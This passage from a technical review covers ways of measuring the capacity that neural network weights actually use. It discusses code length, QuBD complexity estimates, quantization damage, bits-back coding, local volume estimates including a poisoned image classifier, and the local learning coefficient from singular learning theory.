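The networks selected by code length were smaller in every case and closer to the optimum. For the last three languages, they were less than 60% of the length of the network the search started from. But the search did not have to find a correct solution, so the experiment mainly shows that this objective preserves one. A second experiment kept the structure fixed and changed only the weights. On the first three languages, L1 and L2 stayed within 1.2% of the optimum, even though their networks took up to 3.6 times as many bits. Much of the harm in the table therefore seems to come from added units and connections, while the extra digits in the weights did little damage by themselves.

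Code length in this form also changes in jumps as a weight changes, so gradient descent cannot minimise it, which is why these networks are so small.

### Complexity bit by bit

An entropy code uses how often each value occurs, but not how the values are arranged. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) try to measure the arrangement as well. Their method, QuBD, estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights in four steps.

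QuBD rounds every weight to, say, 8 bits, then splits the weight matrix into eight bit-planes. The first holds the first bit of every weight, the second holds the second bit, and so on. It cuts each bit-plane into 4 × 4 blocks and looks up the complexity of every distinct block in a table. The table comes from simulations of a huge number of tiny computer programs, and a block counts as simple if many of those programs print it. QuBD then adds up the complexities of the distinct blocks, plus the logarithm of the number of times each one occurs. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report the result as a fraction of the value for random weights.

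The measured complexity fell during training. In networks that classified small pictures of clothing, it fell as the amount of training data and the test accuracy rose, and it went up again once a network began to overfit. In four Pythia language models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, it was still falling after the loss had levelled off. The size of the raw weights when compressed with the general-purpose program GZIP did not follow the same pattern.

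Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found that in 100 pretrained image models, only the upper bit-planes of the weights were simpler than random ones. In five image classifiers that they also quantized, nearly all the reduction in complexity was in the top five planes, and accuracy held up well until the weights had only 4 to 6 bits. This agrees with the evidence from lossy compression that the trailing digits are mostly unused.

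The size of the effect depends on how the method treats a few extreme weights. When QuBD clipped weights at the 99.9th percentile, the top plane of the median image model had 89% of the complexity of a random plane. Clipping at the 99.99th percentile gave 78%, and no clipping gave 35%. Without clipping, a few outliers stretch the grid so far that most other weights land in the middle and share their leading bits. Much of the apparent structure can therefore come from the shape of the weight distribution, which an ordinary entropy code would also exploit. But some of it depends on how the weights are arranged. When Bakhtiarifard and colleagues reordered the weights of the image classifier ResNet-18 to separate weights from the same filter, the complexity of the leading planes rose by up to 12.5 percentage points.

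QuBD's total also isn't the size of any file that could store the weights, because it records which blocks occur and how often but not where they go. Only 65,536 different 4 × 4 blocks exist. If blocks are random, 90% of them have appeared after about 2.4 million weights, and from then on the total grows almost entirely through the repeat counts. Doubling a random plane of 100 million weights adds 100 million bits of content but only about 65,536 bits to the estimate. The method can compare networks of the same shape, but it doesn't measure how many bits a network uses, and it gives its highest score to an untrained network.

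### Longer training and damage from rounding

If training packs more information into the same weights, rounding them should do more harm. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tested this on small language models with 30 to 220 million parameters and 1.5 to 26 billion training tokens. They rounded the trained weights to various precisions and fitted the rise in loss with the formula

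δ = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c),

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits per weight after rounding, and the other letters are positive constants. Since a and b came out similar, the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. It grows exponentially as P falls. For a given model and precision, there is even a point beyond which more training data makes the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues offer an intuition for this: a model trained on more data compresses more information into its weights, so errors in those weights cost more.

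*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found a similar trend in saved checkpoints of the Pythia models. The damage from quantization grew roughly as the number of training tokens to the power 0.53, so doubling the tokens raised it by about 45%. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) reports that the error also grows with training tokens when the model trains with 4-bit rounding and can adapt to it.

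Rounding damage is easy to measure, but it may not be a reliable gauge of used capacity. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that earlier work mistook the effect of the learning rate for an effect of data. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and most training runs lower it towards the end. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from 4-bit rounding rose early, stayed roughly level over trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, and rose sharply only when the learning rate began to fall.

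They then trained their own models with 160 million parameters on between 10 and 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate had fallen, the damage was about the same in all of them. They also repeated the set-up of Kumar and colleagues. With its original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout the run, damage grew with the amount of data. With a constant rate and a short decline at the end, damage grew more slowly in a model with 70 million parameters and did not grow in one with 160 million.

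This is strong evidence against reading rounding damage as a count of the information learned from data. In the same experiments, rounding damaged models with similar losses by different amounts because they had trained at different learning rates. A weaker version of the intuition may still hold. At a high learning rate the weights keep jumping about, so their last digits are mostly noise, and as the rate falls they settle on more exact values. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the loss became more sharply curved around the weights as the learning rate fell, so the same change to a weight raised the loss more. On this view, damage measures the precision that the final weights need, which the training schedule can change without much change in what the network has learned.

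### A budget for each layer

A single figure for the whole network doesn't show the large differences between layers. QuBD's estimates for the leading bit-planes of the image classifier ResNet-50 ranged from nearly 0% to nearly 100% of the random level, depending on the layer. In *Curvature-Weighted Capacity Allocation*, Amaefuna, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) use the MDL trade-off to decide how much each layer should keep.

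They start by scoring layers. If g is the gradient of the loss for one layer's weights and H is a matrix describing how the loss curves as those weights change, the layer's gain is gᵀH⁻¹g. Half of this number is the largest fall in loss that a quadratic approximation predicts from changing that layer alone. Dividing each gain by the sum over all layers gives a score q. To prune, they choose the fraction ρ to remove from each layer so as to minimise the sum over layers of

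b·n·(1 − ρ) + η·q·ρ²,

subject to a target for the total number of weights removed. Here n is the number of weights in the layer, b is the number of bits per weight, and η sets the price of damage. (Their general version raises q to an adjustable power.) The first term is the model's share of the code length, and the second stands in for the extra bits that the data would need. The solution removes a fraction proportional to n/q, up to a cap. For two layers of equal size with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 and a target of 50%, it removes 80% of the first and 20% of the second.

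A matching formula distributes extra capacity as additional small adapters. It was compared on Mistral-7B with LayerIF, an earlier rule of thumb, using the same layer scores. Mean accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 80.4% with LayerIF to 83.1% with the formula in one variant, and from 83.4% to 84.1% in another. On Gemma-7B the two methods tied.

The pruning results were no better than LayerIF's overall. On Mistral-7B they were almost identical, partly because the cap was 51% and the target was 50%, so the two layers in the example would lose 51% and 49%. On Gemma-7B the new rule did better with one pruning method (33.3% against 32.9%) and worse with the other two, by 2.8 and 1.6 points.

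None of this measures the bits in a layer. Amaefuna and colleagues describe their objectives as inspired by MDL rather than as real code lengths, and their experiments used LayerIF's scores instead of the gain for speed. The gain would also be a doubtful measure of used capacity, because it estimates how much the loss could still fall if the layer changed. When a layer has finished learning, its gradient and gain are both zero, however much the network relies on that layer.

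### The one-bit floor

Plain quantization gives every retained weight the same number of bits, and each weight needs at least one bit to take either of two values. A model with 8 billion retained weights therefore takes up at least one gigabyte, even if it was trained on only ten sentences.

Entropy coding can bring the average below one bit per weight, as Conzelmann and Bamler often found in their image networks. In the third attempt in the worked example, the average was 0.67 bits. The saving comes from the zeros, since only one weight in eight is nonzero. Each nonzero weight takes 5.3 bits, of which 4.3 encode its position and one encodes its sign. The signs in trained language models are close to evenly split, so a code that treats each weight separately can't shorten the sign bit.

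A network can easily have learned less than this. Even at one bit per weight, the million-weight classifier in Blier and Ollivier's example takes six times as many bits as are needed to encode the CIFAR-10 labels.

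## Bits-back coding and the precision each weight needs

Bits-back coding removes the minimum of one bit per weight that quantization requires. When many values of a weight would do equally well, the sender uses bits from another message to choose which value to send. The receiver later recovers those bits, so their number is subtracted from the description length of the weights. Hinton and van Camp applied this idea to neural networks and named it in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the scheme to a 1990 paper by Wallace.

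### How the receiver gets the bits back

Hinton and van Camp imagine a sender who has a set of inputs with their correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender wants to convey the outputs using a neural network. Both know the network's architecture and agree on a prior P for each weight. Training gives the sender a posterior distribution Q for each weight instead of a single value. The posterior is wide if the weight can vary a lot without spoiling the predictions, and narrow if it can't.

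1. The sender takes random-looking bits, such as an encrypted message that also needs delivering, and uses them to draw an exact value w from Q on a very fine grid with spacing t.
2. The sender encodes w using the prior, which takes −log₂ t − log₂ P(w) bits.
3. The sender encodes the differences between the network's predictions and the correct outputs.
4. The receiver decodes the weights and the differences, and now has the correct outputs too.
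5. The receiver runs the sender's learning algorithm on the same data and gets the same Q. From Q and w, the receiver works out which random bits led to w. There are −log₂ t − log₂ Q(w) of them.

The recovered bits were worth sending anyway, so they don't count towards the cost of the weight. The grid spacing cancels, and the average net cost is

KL(Q ‖ P) = the average, over draws from Q, of log₂(Q(w)/P(w)).

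This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. Write N(m, s²) for a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. With the prior N(0, 1), the cost in bits is

log₂(1/s) + (s² + m² − 1)/(2 ln 2).

The table shows three posteriors with a grid spacing of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth.

| Posterior | Bits sent | Bits recovered | Net cost |
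|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 22.0 | 22.0 | 0 |
| N(0.5, 0.1²) | 21.5 | 18.7 | 2.8 |
| N(0.5, 0.01²) | 21.5 | 15.4 | 6.1 |

A finer grid would add the same number of bits to both middle columns. Making a narrow posterior ten times narrower adds 3.3 bits to the net code length.

The first row describes an idle weight, whose value has no effect on the predictions. A posterior narrower than the prior would not shorten the encoding of the data, and it would lengthen the encoding of the weight. The total description length is therefore shortest when the posterior equals the prior, and the receiver then recovers every bit the sender used to encode the weight. A weight that matters only slightly adds a fraction of a bit to the description length.

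Directions in weight space that don't affect the output are harder to handle when they involve several weights. Hinton and van Camp gave every weight its own independent noise, and they note that this overstates the information when the noise in different weights is correlated. Suppose a network uses only the sum of two weights, which must be 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A posterior that lets the weights move in opposite directions requires 3.5 bits, all of them to specify the sum. With independent noise, each weight needs a standard deviation of 0.07, and the pair requires 6.6 bits.

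Honkela and Valpola show that the total code for the weights and data is shortest when Q is the exact Bayesian posterior, which is the prior updated on the training data. Any other Q lengthens the code by its divergence from the exact posterior. Nobody can compute that posterior for a large network, so in practice the total is an upper bound on the shortest length.

### The peptide experiment

Hinton and van Camp tested the method by predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 numbers describing each one. The network had 521 weights but only 105 training examples. Without any penalty it overfitted badly, and its squared error on 420 test molecules was 97% of the error from always guessing the average. Minimizing the description length reduced this to 29%, compared with 32% for the best ordinary weight decay. The prior was a mixture of five Gaussians that adapted to the weights,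 and Hinton and van Camp did not count the bits needed to describe it.

A network whose weights were all equal and negative, apart from the output bias, had a shorter description than the network that reached 29%, but it did no better than guessing the average. Hinton and van Camp called this a serious embarrassment, either for the MDL principle or for their way of describing the weights. They avoided this solution by counting only 5% of the weights' description length at first and raising that fraction in steps.

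Cutting the squared error on 105 outputs to 29% shortens the description of the data by roughly 95 bits. Sending the useful network therefore shortens the total description only if its weights take fewer than 95 bits, or an average of 0.18 bits each. A code that uses too many bits for correlated weights can easily exceed that. The experiment also shows that the network with the shortest total description may not be the one whose capacity someone wants to measure.

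### Turning the divergence into a file

The receiver in this protocol ends up with the training data as well as the network, and needs both to recover the spare bits. Someone who wants to store only the network therefore can't recover those bits this way.

Two compression methods from 2017 used the theory but stored ordinary fixed weights. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (Ullrich, Meeds and Welling, 2017) learned the prior along with the weights. The prior was a mixture of 17 Gaussians, one with its centre fixed at zero. During retraining the weights gathered around the Gaussians' centres, so the file needed to store only the centres and which centre each weight was assigned to. The method made a small digit classifier 64 times smaller, and accuracy fell from 98.11% to 98.06%.

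Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, also learned the width of each weight's posterior. They used the widths to choose the number of bits per weight in each layer, and a related measure to remove whole units. In one version of the image classifier VGG, the eight layers with 512 channels shrank to between 11 and 26 channels each, and five of the eight needed only 5 bits per weight. When they instead fine-tuned the network with a small learning rate, it kept its original accuracy but still needed high precision, because the posteriors had not widened enough.

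*Minimal Random Code Learning* (Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) gives a way to store a network without the training data, using close to as many bits as the KL divergence between the network's weight distribution and the prior. The sender and receiver share a random-number generator and its seed, so both can produce the same numbered list of draws from the prior.

1. The sender generates the first K draws, where K is 2 to the power of the KL divergence in bits.
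2. The sender gives each draw the weight Q(w)/P(w), which is high where the posterior favours a value more than the prior does.
3. The sender picks one draw at random, with probability proportional to that weight, and sends its number in the list. This takes log₂ K bits, which is the KL divergence.
4. The receiver generates the same list and looks up the draw.

K is about 7 for the posterior N(0.5, 0.1²) and about 69 for N(0.5, 0.01²). For an idle weight, K is 1, so the sender and receiver both take the first draw and the sender transmits nothing.

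A list this short can fail, since there is about a 35% chance that none of seven draws from N(0, 1) falls within 0.2 of 0.5. Three extra bits lengthen the list to 55 draws and cut that chance to about 1 in 4,000. Havasi and colleagues use a theorem about importance sampling to show that a list somewhat longer than K is enough for a good approximation, though a list of length K worked well in their experiments.

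The length of the list also grows exponentially with the number of bits, so a 1,000-bit network would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws. Havasi and colleagues therefore split the weights at random into blocks, each with a small budget such as 16 bits, which requires 65,536 draws. After choosing the values for one block, they freeze them and continue training the remaining weights, which can compensate for a poor choice.

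The next table gives their results for a digit classifier, LeNet-5, and for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Method | Size | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Uncompressed | 1,720 kB | 0.7% |
| LeNet-5 | Deep Compression | 44 kB | 0.8% |
| LeNet-5 | Bayesian compression | 2.3 kB | 1.0% |
| LeNet-5 | Minimal random code, lowest error | 3.03 kB | 0.69% |
| LeNet-5 | Minimal random code, smallest file | 1.52 kB | 0.96% |
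| VGG-16 | Uncompressed | 60 MB | 6.5% |
| VGG-16 | Bayesian compression | 525 kB | 9.2% |
| VGG-16 | Minimal random code, lowest error | 384 kB | 6.57% |
| VGG-16 | Minimal random code, smallest file | 135 kB | 10.0% |

At almost unchanged error, VGG-16 takes 0.2 bits per original weight and LeNet-5 takes 0.06, both far below the one-bit floor. But Havasi and colleagues trained the networks to be compressible and made some groups of weights share a value, and this sharing typically improved compression by a factor of about 1.5. The sizes therefore don't apply to the original networks, as with Deep Compression. The 384-kilobyte VGG-16 file is still about 18 times as long as a plain list of the CIFAR-10 training labels, which fits Blier and Ollivier's finding that codes of this family compress such labels poorly.

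Bits-back coding saves less on a language model that is already trained. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (2024) starts from models in a form where rotating certain weight matrices leaves the function unchanged. The encoder removes bits already written to the file, uses them to choose a random rotation, and stores the rotated weights. The decoder turns the weights back to a standard orientation, works out which rotation the encoder chose, and restores the removed bits. It needs no training data because it can identify the rotation from the weights alone. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) reports a saving of up to 5–7% of storage.

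### Local volume

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start with a network trained in the ordinary way. They estimate the probability that a random draw from the initialisation distribution would land near the trained weights and behave almost as the trained network does. They call this probability the local volume. If it is 1/1,024, the description length is 10 bits. This is the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior when the posterior is the prior restricted to that neighbourhood.

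They compare behaviour by averaging the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions over a set of inputs, and usually allow a divergence of 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). This divergence sets the loss tolerance, while the KL divergence in bits-back coding compares distributions over weights.

Measuring the neighbourhood by its probability under a Gaussian prior keeps its size finite. In a set of small images of handwritten digits, some pixels are blank in every test image, so the weights attached to them can take any value without changing the network's outputs on those images. The neighbourhood therefore has infinite volume. Its probability under the prior is at most one, and including the weights attached to blank pixels doesn't change it.

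The estimator adapts a method by Huang and colleagues. It starts at the trained weights, picks a random direction and searches for the distance r at which behaviour crosses the tolerance. After k such measurements in a network with n parameters, the estimate for a uniform measure is

volume ≈ Vₙ · (r₁ⁿ + r₂ⁿ + … + r_kⁿ)/k,

where Vₙ is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. For a Gaussian prior, the calculation replaces rⁿ with the prior's density added up along the ray. Only points that a straight line from the centre can reach without crossing the tolerance count towards the volume.

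In high dimensions this estimate is nearly always far too low. Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half with radius 1 and half with radius 100, so that it has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. A random direction has a component along every axis, so the short axes limit r to about 1.4. The estimate is then too small by a factor of about 10⁸⁴⁹, which adds 2,800 bits to the description length. The formula is correct on average only because of extremely rare directions that run almost entirely along the long axes, and no practical sample includes one.

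This error mostly affects idle weights. If the long radii grew from 100 to a million, the true volume would rise by a factor of 10²⁰⁰⁰, but a typical r would stay at 1.4, so the estimated volume would barely change.

The chance that the method overestimates the volume by a factor of 10ᵐ or more is at most 1 in 10ᵐ, by Markov's inequality. The method therefore gives a lower bound on volume and an upper bound on bits, with a negligible risk of error.

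Scherlis and Belrose improve the bound with preconditioning, which samples flat directions more often. They stretch each random direction along the axes where the network tolerates larger changes, measure r, and correct for the stretching. If the region were an ellipsoid, the ideal stretching would give its exact volume from a single direction. For large networks, they base the stretching on the record of each weight's recent squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already keeps, since small gradients suggest a flat direction. In a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters, this worked about as well as using each weight's own curvature, and much better than no preconditioning. To their surprise, the full curvature matrix barely helped.

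### A poisoned image network

Scherlis and Belrose also trained two versions of ConvNeXt, an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. For the "poisoned" version, they added a loss term that encouraged bad performance on a separate set of images. This network fitted its normal training images but did worse on new ones.

The poisoned network had the smaller local volume, and so the longer description, with or without preconditioning. The measurement did not use the poison set, and it gave the same ordering on 1,024 ordinary test images and on clean training images, where the two networks' behaviour was indistinguishable. This is good evidence that local volume can reveal extra information in the weights even on data where that information causes no visible errors. Presumably the weights that produced the bad answers also helped to process normal images. Information in weights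 that do not affect the network's outputs on the test data would not reduce the volume.

For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume, because the extra term was only slowing its learning. Its volume fell below the other network's late in the run, at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation and poison images began to diverge strongly.

Local volume tended to fall during training, so description length rose. In the language model Pythia 31M, the volume dropped quickly at first and then declined smoothly. QuBD's estimates, by contrast, fell during training because they are highest for random weights. Local volume uses the distribution of those random weights as its prior, so only the precision needed to keep the behaviour adds bits to the description length.

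A longer description need not mean a worse network. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) confirmed on two image datasets that wrongly labelled examples reduce the volume, and found that correctly labelled examples also reduce it, but by less. Under a uniform prior, their fitted curves imply that ten times as much data adds about 0.6 bits per parameter in a simple network trained on handwritten digits and about 0.3 in a convolutional network trained on the same task.

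They also trained small networks on modular arithmetic, where test accuracy can jump long after the training loss has levelled off. The volume shrank steadily throughout training. Yet Fan and colleagues cite compression experiments in which such networks become simpler as they generalise, so a simple algorithm can evidently require precise weights. They used Huang and colleagues' original estimator, so their volume estimates have the same downward bias, but they compared only networks with the same architecture.

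Scherlis and Belrose consider their results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, the idea that training tends to find networks that generalise because those networks take up more of weight space. The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks with binary weights and found that gradient training generalised better than random sampling, but that its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew.

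### Rescaling the weights

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) argues against inferring much from how far weights can move without raising the loss much. Scaling up a ReLU unit's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor changes how far each weight can move, but the network still computes the same function.

The earlier network has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output. Doubling the hidden units' 101,000 incoming weights and biases doubles the range over which each can vary, and halving the 1,000 outgoing weights halves their ranges. The volume of a small neighbourhood therefore grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A description length that depends only on this volume falls by 100,000 bits, although the network computes exactly the same function. Dinh and colleagues also prove that rescaling can make the curvature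 of the loss arbitrarily large, and that the full region of nearly constant loss around a minimum has infinite volume in ordinary units.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to the KL divergence, which stays the same if someone measures a weight in different units and converts both the prior and the posterior. For example, halving every value turns N(0.5, 0.1²) into N(0.25, 0.05²) and the prior N(0, 1) into N(0, 0.5²), and the KL divergence is still 2.8 bits. Dinh and colleagues themselves point out this difference between KL divergence and flatness.

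Rescaling a network's weights while keeping the prior fixed can change their description length, even if the network computes the same function. Suppose a hidden unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, and each has a posterior with a standard deviation of 1% of its value. With the prior N(0, 1), encoding the pair takes 13.3 bits. If the weights become 10 and 0.1 with the same relative precision, the unit has the same effect on the output, but encoding the pair takes 84 bits, mainly because 10 is improbable under the prior.

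The fixed prior limits how far the description length can fall, because very large weights take many bits to encode. But two networks with identical behaviour can still get different description lengths. A fair comparison would use the equivalent version of each network with the shortest description, or include all the equivalent versions in one neighbourhood. Scherlis and Belrose's straight-line neighbourhoods do neither in general.

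### The estimate for Pythia 31M

For Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a local volume of about 10^(−3.6×10⁸). The description length is the negative base-2 logarithm of that volume, or about 1.2 billion bits. A 32-bit copy of the model, *pythia-31m* from the Analytics Club at ETH Zürich, takes up 122 megabytes, which at four bytes per parameter means about 30.5 million parameters. The estimate is therefore about 39 bits per parameter.

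EleutherAI's original release, *pythia-31m*, stores its weights at 16 bits each, or 0.49 billion bits in total. The estimate is about two and a half times that, so it is a looser upper bound on used capacity than the size of the uncompressed file.

The prior may account for some of the excess. If training moves a weight ten standard deviations from the centre of a Gaussian prior, that distance alone adds 72 bits to the weight's description length. The true local volume could therefore in principle be so small that it implies more bits than the file contains.

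Weights that had no effect on the test suggest that the estimator is also at fault. Scherlis and Belrose checked Pythia 31M's behaviour on 20 text sequences with 10,926 tokens in total. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-14m-deduped*, Pythia 31M has 4.7 million parameters outside its embeddings and uses vectors of 256 numbers. The remaining parameters are enough for one input vector and one output vector for each of about 50,000 tokens. At least 39,000 of the input vectors belong to tokens that never occurred in the test text, so about 10 million parameters, a third of the network, had no effect on the measured behaviour. These parameters should need no bits, but then the others would need an implausible 59 bits each.

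How the volume changes with the tolerance points to the same problem. Scherlis and Belrose found that Pythia's local volume was roughly proportional to the tolerance raised to the power n/2, so halving the tolerance added half a bit per parameter. We would expect this if every parameter mattered and the divergence grew with the square of the distance. If only d independent directions mattered, the exponent should be d/2, because only the prior would limit the volume in the other directions. Studies of the local learning coefficient, the corresponding exponent for the training loss at very small tolerances, find values below n/2.

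Scherlis and Belrose suggest two explanations. The first is that matching the network's predictions is stricter than matching its loss, so fewer directions are flat. The second is that the Gaussian prior limits how much flat directions contribute. The first could explain part of the difference, but neither explains the unused input vectors, which cannot affect predictions on the test text and whose share of the prior does not depend on the tolerance.

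A simpler explanation is the sampling method. Practically every random ray has some component in a direction that matters, so the divergence along it grows with the square of the distance. The distance r is then proportional to the square root of the tolerance, and rⁿ to the tolerance raised to the power n/2, whether one tenth of the directions matter or all of them. The measured exponent is therefore no evidence that Pythia lacks idle directions. Scherlis and Belrose propose checking their estimates against a slower method that takes random steps through weight space instead of measuring distances along straight lines.

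## Degenerate directions and the local learning coefficient

Local volume depends on the prior and the loss tolerance, and rescaling the weights can change it. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, instead describes how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the tolerance decreases.

In a regular model, different weights always give different outputs, and the loss curves upwards in every direction around its minimum. Neural networks are singular, so the loss around a minimum can stay exactly flat along some directions, or rise so slowly that its curvature is zero. This flatness is called degeneracy. On this view, degeneracy leaves some of a network's capacity unused, and a single exponent, the local learning coefficient, measures it.

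### The volume law

Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of weight space near a minimum where the loss is within ε of its lowest value. In a regular model with d weights, the excess loss close to the minimum is a₁w₁² + a₂w₂² + … + a_d·w_d², with every a positive. This region is an ellipsoid with half-axes √(ε/a₁), √(ε/a₂) and so on, so V(ε) is a constant times ε^(d/2), and the curvatures aᵢ affect only the constant.

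The table shows what happens to two weights, each between −1 and 1, under four different losses.

| Excess loss | Area within ε | Exponent | Share of the square at ε = 0.0001 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 0.008% | 13.6 |
| w₁² | 4√ε | 1/2 | 1% | 6.6 |
| w₁²w₂² | 4√ε + 2√ε · ln(1/ε) | 1/2 | 5.6% | 4.2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε | 1/4 | 19% | 2.4 |

The first loss is regular, and its exponent is d/2 = 1. In the second, w₂ is idle and the exponent halves. The last comes from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023). At the point where both weights are zero, its curvature is zero in every direction, and either weight can move alone without raising the loss. Counting flat directions would suggest that both weights are idle. But moving both together raises the loss, so the exponent is 1/4 rather than 0. For a given w₂, the loss stays within ε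 as long as w₁ is no larger than √ε/w₂², and adding up these ranges over the square gives the area.

The general law, for small ε, is

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−ln ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the whole number m is its multiplicity. The proof relies on a theorem by Heisuke Hironaka. If the loss is analytic, meaning that power series describe it, then a change of coordinates near any point turns the excess loss into a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · …, times a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates also multiplies volumes by a factor proportional to u₁^(h₁) · u₂^(h₂) · ….

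With a single coordinate, the loss is within ε when u is at most ε^(1/2k). Integrating u^h over that range gives a constant times ε^((h+1)/2k). With several coordinates, the smallest of these exponents dominates, because a small ε raised to a smaller power is a larger number. So λ is the smallest value of (h+1)/2k, and m is the number of coordinates with that value. Each of these coordinates beyond the first contributes a logarithmic factor, as in the third row of the table.

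The last row is already a product of powers, with ratios of 1/2 and 1/4, so λ is 1/4. For the first row, setting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns the loss into u₁²(1 + u₂²) and multiplies areas by u₁. The ratio is (1 + 1)/2, which gives λ = 1 as before.

Halving an already small tolerance in the loss adds about λ bits to the description of the weights, where λ is the local learning coefficient. In a regular model this is half a bit per parameter, and degeneracy can only reduce it.

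Lau and colleagues proved that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged. Such a change multiplies the volume by a factor that stays between two fixed limits, which affects only the constant c. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network therefore does not change λ. This answers Dinh and colleagues' objection only for the exponent, because the number of bits at any actual tolerance still depends on c.

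A low λ also doesn't mean that the network computes something simple. Lau and colleagues describe a model with one weight w that mixes two functions, w⁸ · f₁ + (1 − w⁸) · f₂, where f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes f₁, and λ is 1/2. At w = 0 it computes the lookup table, and λ is only 1/16, because the output barely changes as w moves away from zero. They consider the example contrived, since the weights of a real network act more like source code than like a setting that mixes two ready-made functions. But they have no proof that λ tracks simplicity in real networks.

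### A two-part code for singular models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) connect the exponent to MDL in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They assume that the sender and receiver of the encoded message share the network's architecture.

1. They agree on a finite list of probability distributions, dense enough that everything the network can express is within a KL divergence of ε from some entry.
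2. They give each entry a probability roughly equal to the share of weight space that produces something within ε of it. Its codeword then takes log₂(total volume/V(ε)) bits.
3. The sender fits the network to n data points, sends the codeword of the nearest entry, and encodes the data with that entry.

A denser list shortens the code for the data but lengthens the codewords. Even the best fit to n data points misses the true distribution by an amount proportional to 1/n, so there is no point in making ε much smaller than that. Putting ε = a/n into the volume law, where a is a constant, gives the code's redundancy, the number of bits beyond those of a code built from the true distribution:

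redundancy = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

For a regular model, the leading term is (d/2) log n. The earlier example with 10,000 weights and one unknown probability q fits this formula, since half of log₂ 10,000 is 6.6 and the shortest message stated q to six binary digits. For a network with a million weights and a million data points, the regular formula gives 10 million bits. If degeneracy lowered λ to 10,000, the leading term would be 200,000 bits.

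The same formula shows when a more complex solution gives a shorter total message. Suppose one solution has a λ of 100, and another has a λ of 150 but encodes each data point in 0.01 fewer bits. The second gives the shorter message only when there are more than about 82,000 data points.

The theorem assumes that the network can express the true distribution exactly and that the data points are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the second assumption a severe weakness for language. They address this in pretraining by treating each full-length chunk of text as one data point, but that approach doesn't cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

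### From the exponent to bits per weight

The theorem describes an ideal code. To connect it with ordinary quantization, Urdshals and colleagues use a less formal argument. Rounding all d weights to a grid with spacing t puts the trained weights in a cell of volume t^d. If the whole cell lies inside the region where the loss is within ε, rounding cannot exceed the tolerance. They replace this condition with an easier one, that the cell's volume is no larger than V(ε). Solving for the number of grid points per weight, which is proportional to 1/t, gives

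bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

A grid cell can have the same volume as the low-loss region and still not fit inside it. In the table's second row, where w₂ is idle, the region at ε = 0.0001 is a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long. A square cell of the same area is 0.2 wide, so rounding could move w₁ by 0.1 and raise the loss to 100 times the tolerance. The volume comparison gives 3.3 bits per weight, but a square grid whose cells fit inside the strip needs 6.6 bits per weight, even for w₂, which does not affect the loss.

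The formula is therefore closer to a lower limit for even grids than to a prediction. It would be more accurate for a code that could use a coarser grid along idle directions, including those that combine many weights. The argument also omits the constant c, which matters unless ε is extremely small.

### Estimating the exponent by sampling

Nobody can work out λ exactly for a large nonlinear network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it with a random walk around the trained weights w*. At each step, the walk moves a little way down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, a little way back towards w*, and a little way in a random direction. This method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), approximately visits weights w with probability proportional to

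exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the average loss on n data points, β controls how much the loss restrains the walk, and γ sets the pull towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss along the walk − loss at w*).

The formula follows from the volume law. If V(ε) grows as ε^λ and only the loss restrains the walk, the average excess loss is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ. Each ordinary curved direction adds 1/2 to λ, while an exactly flat direction adds nothing, however far the walk drifts along it. The straight-line measurements that Scherlis and Belrose used to estimate local volume barely respond to flat directions, so sampling is in principle a better way to detect unused weights.

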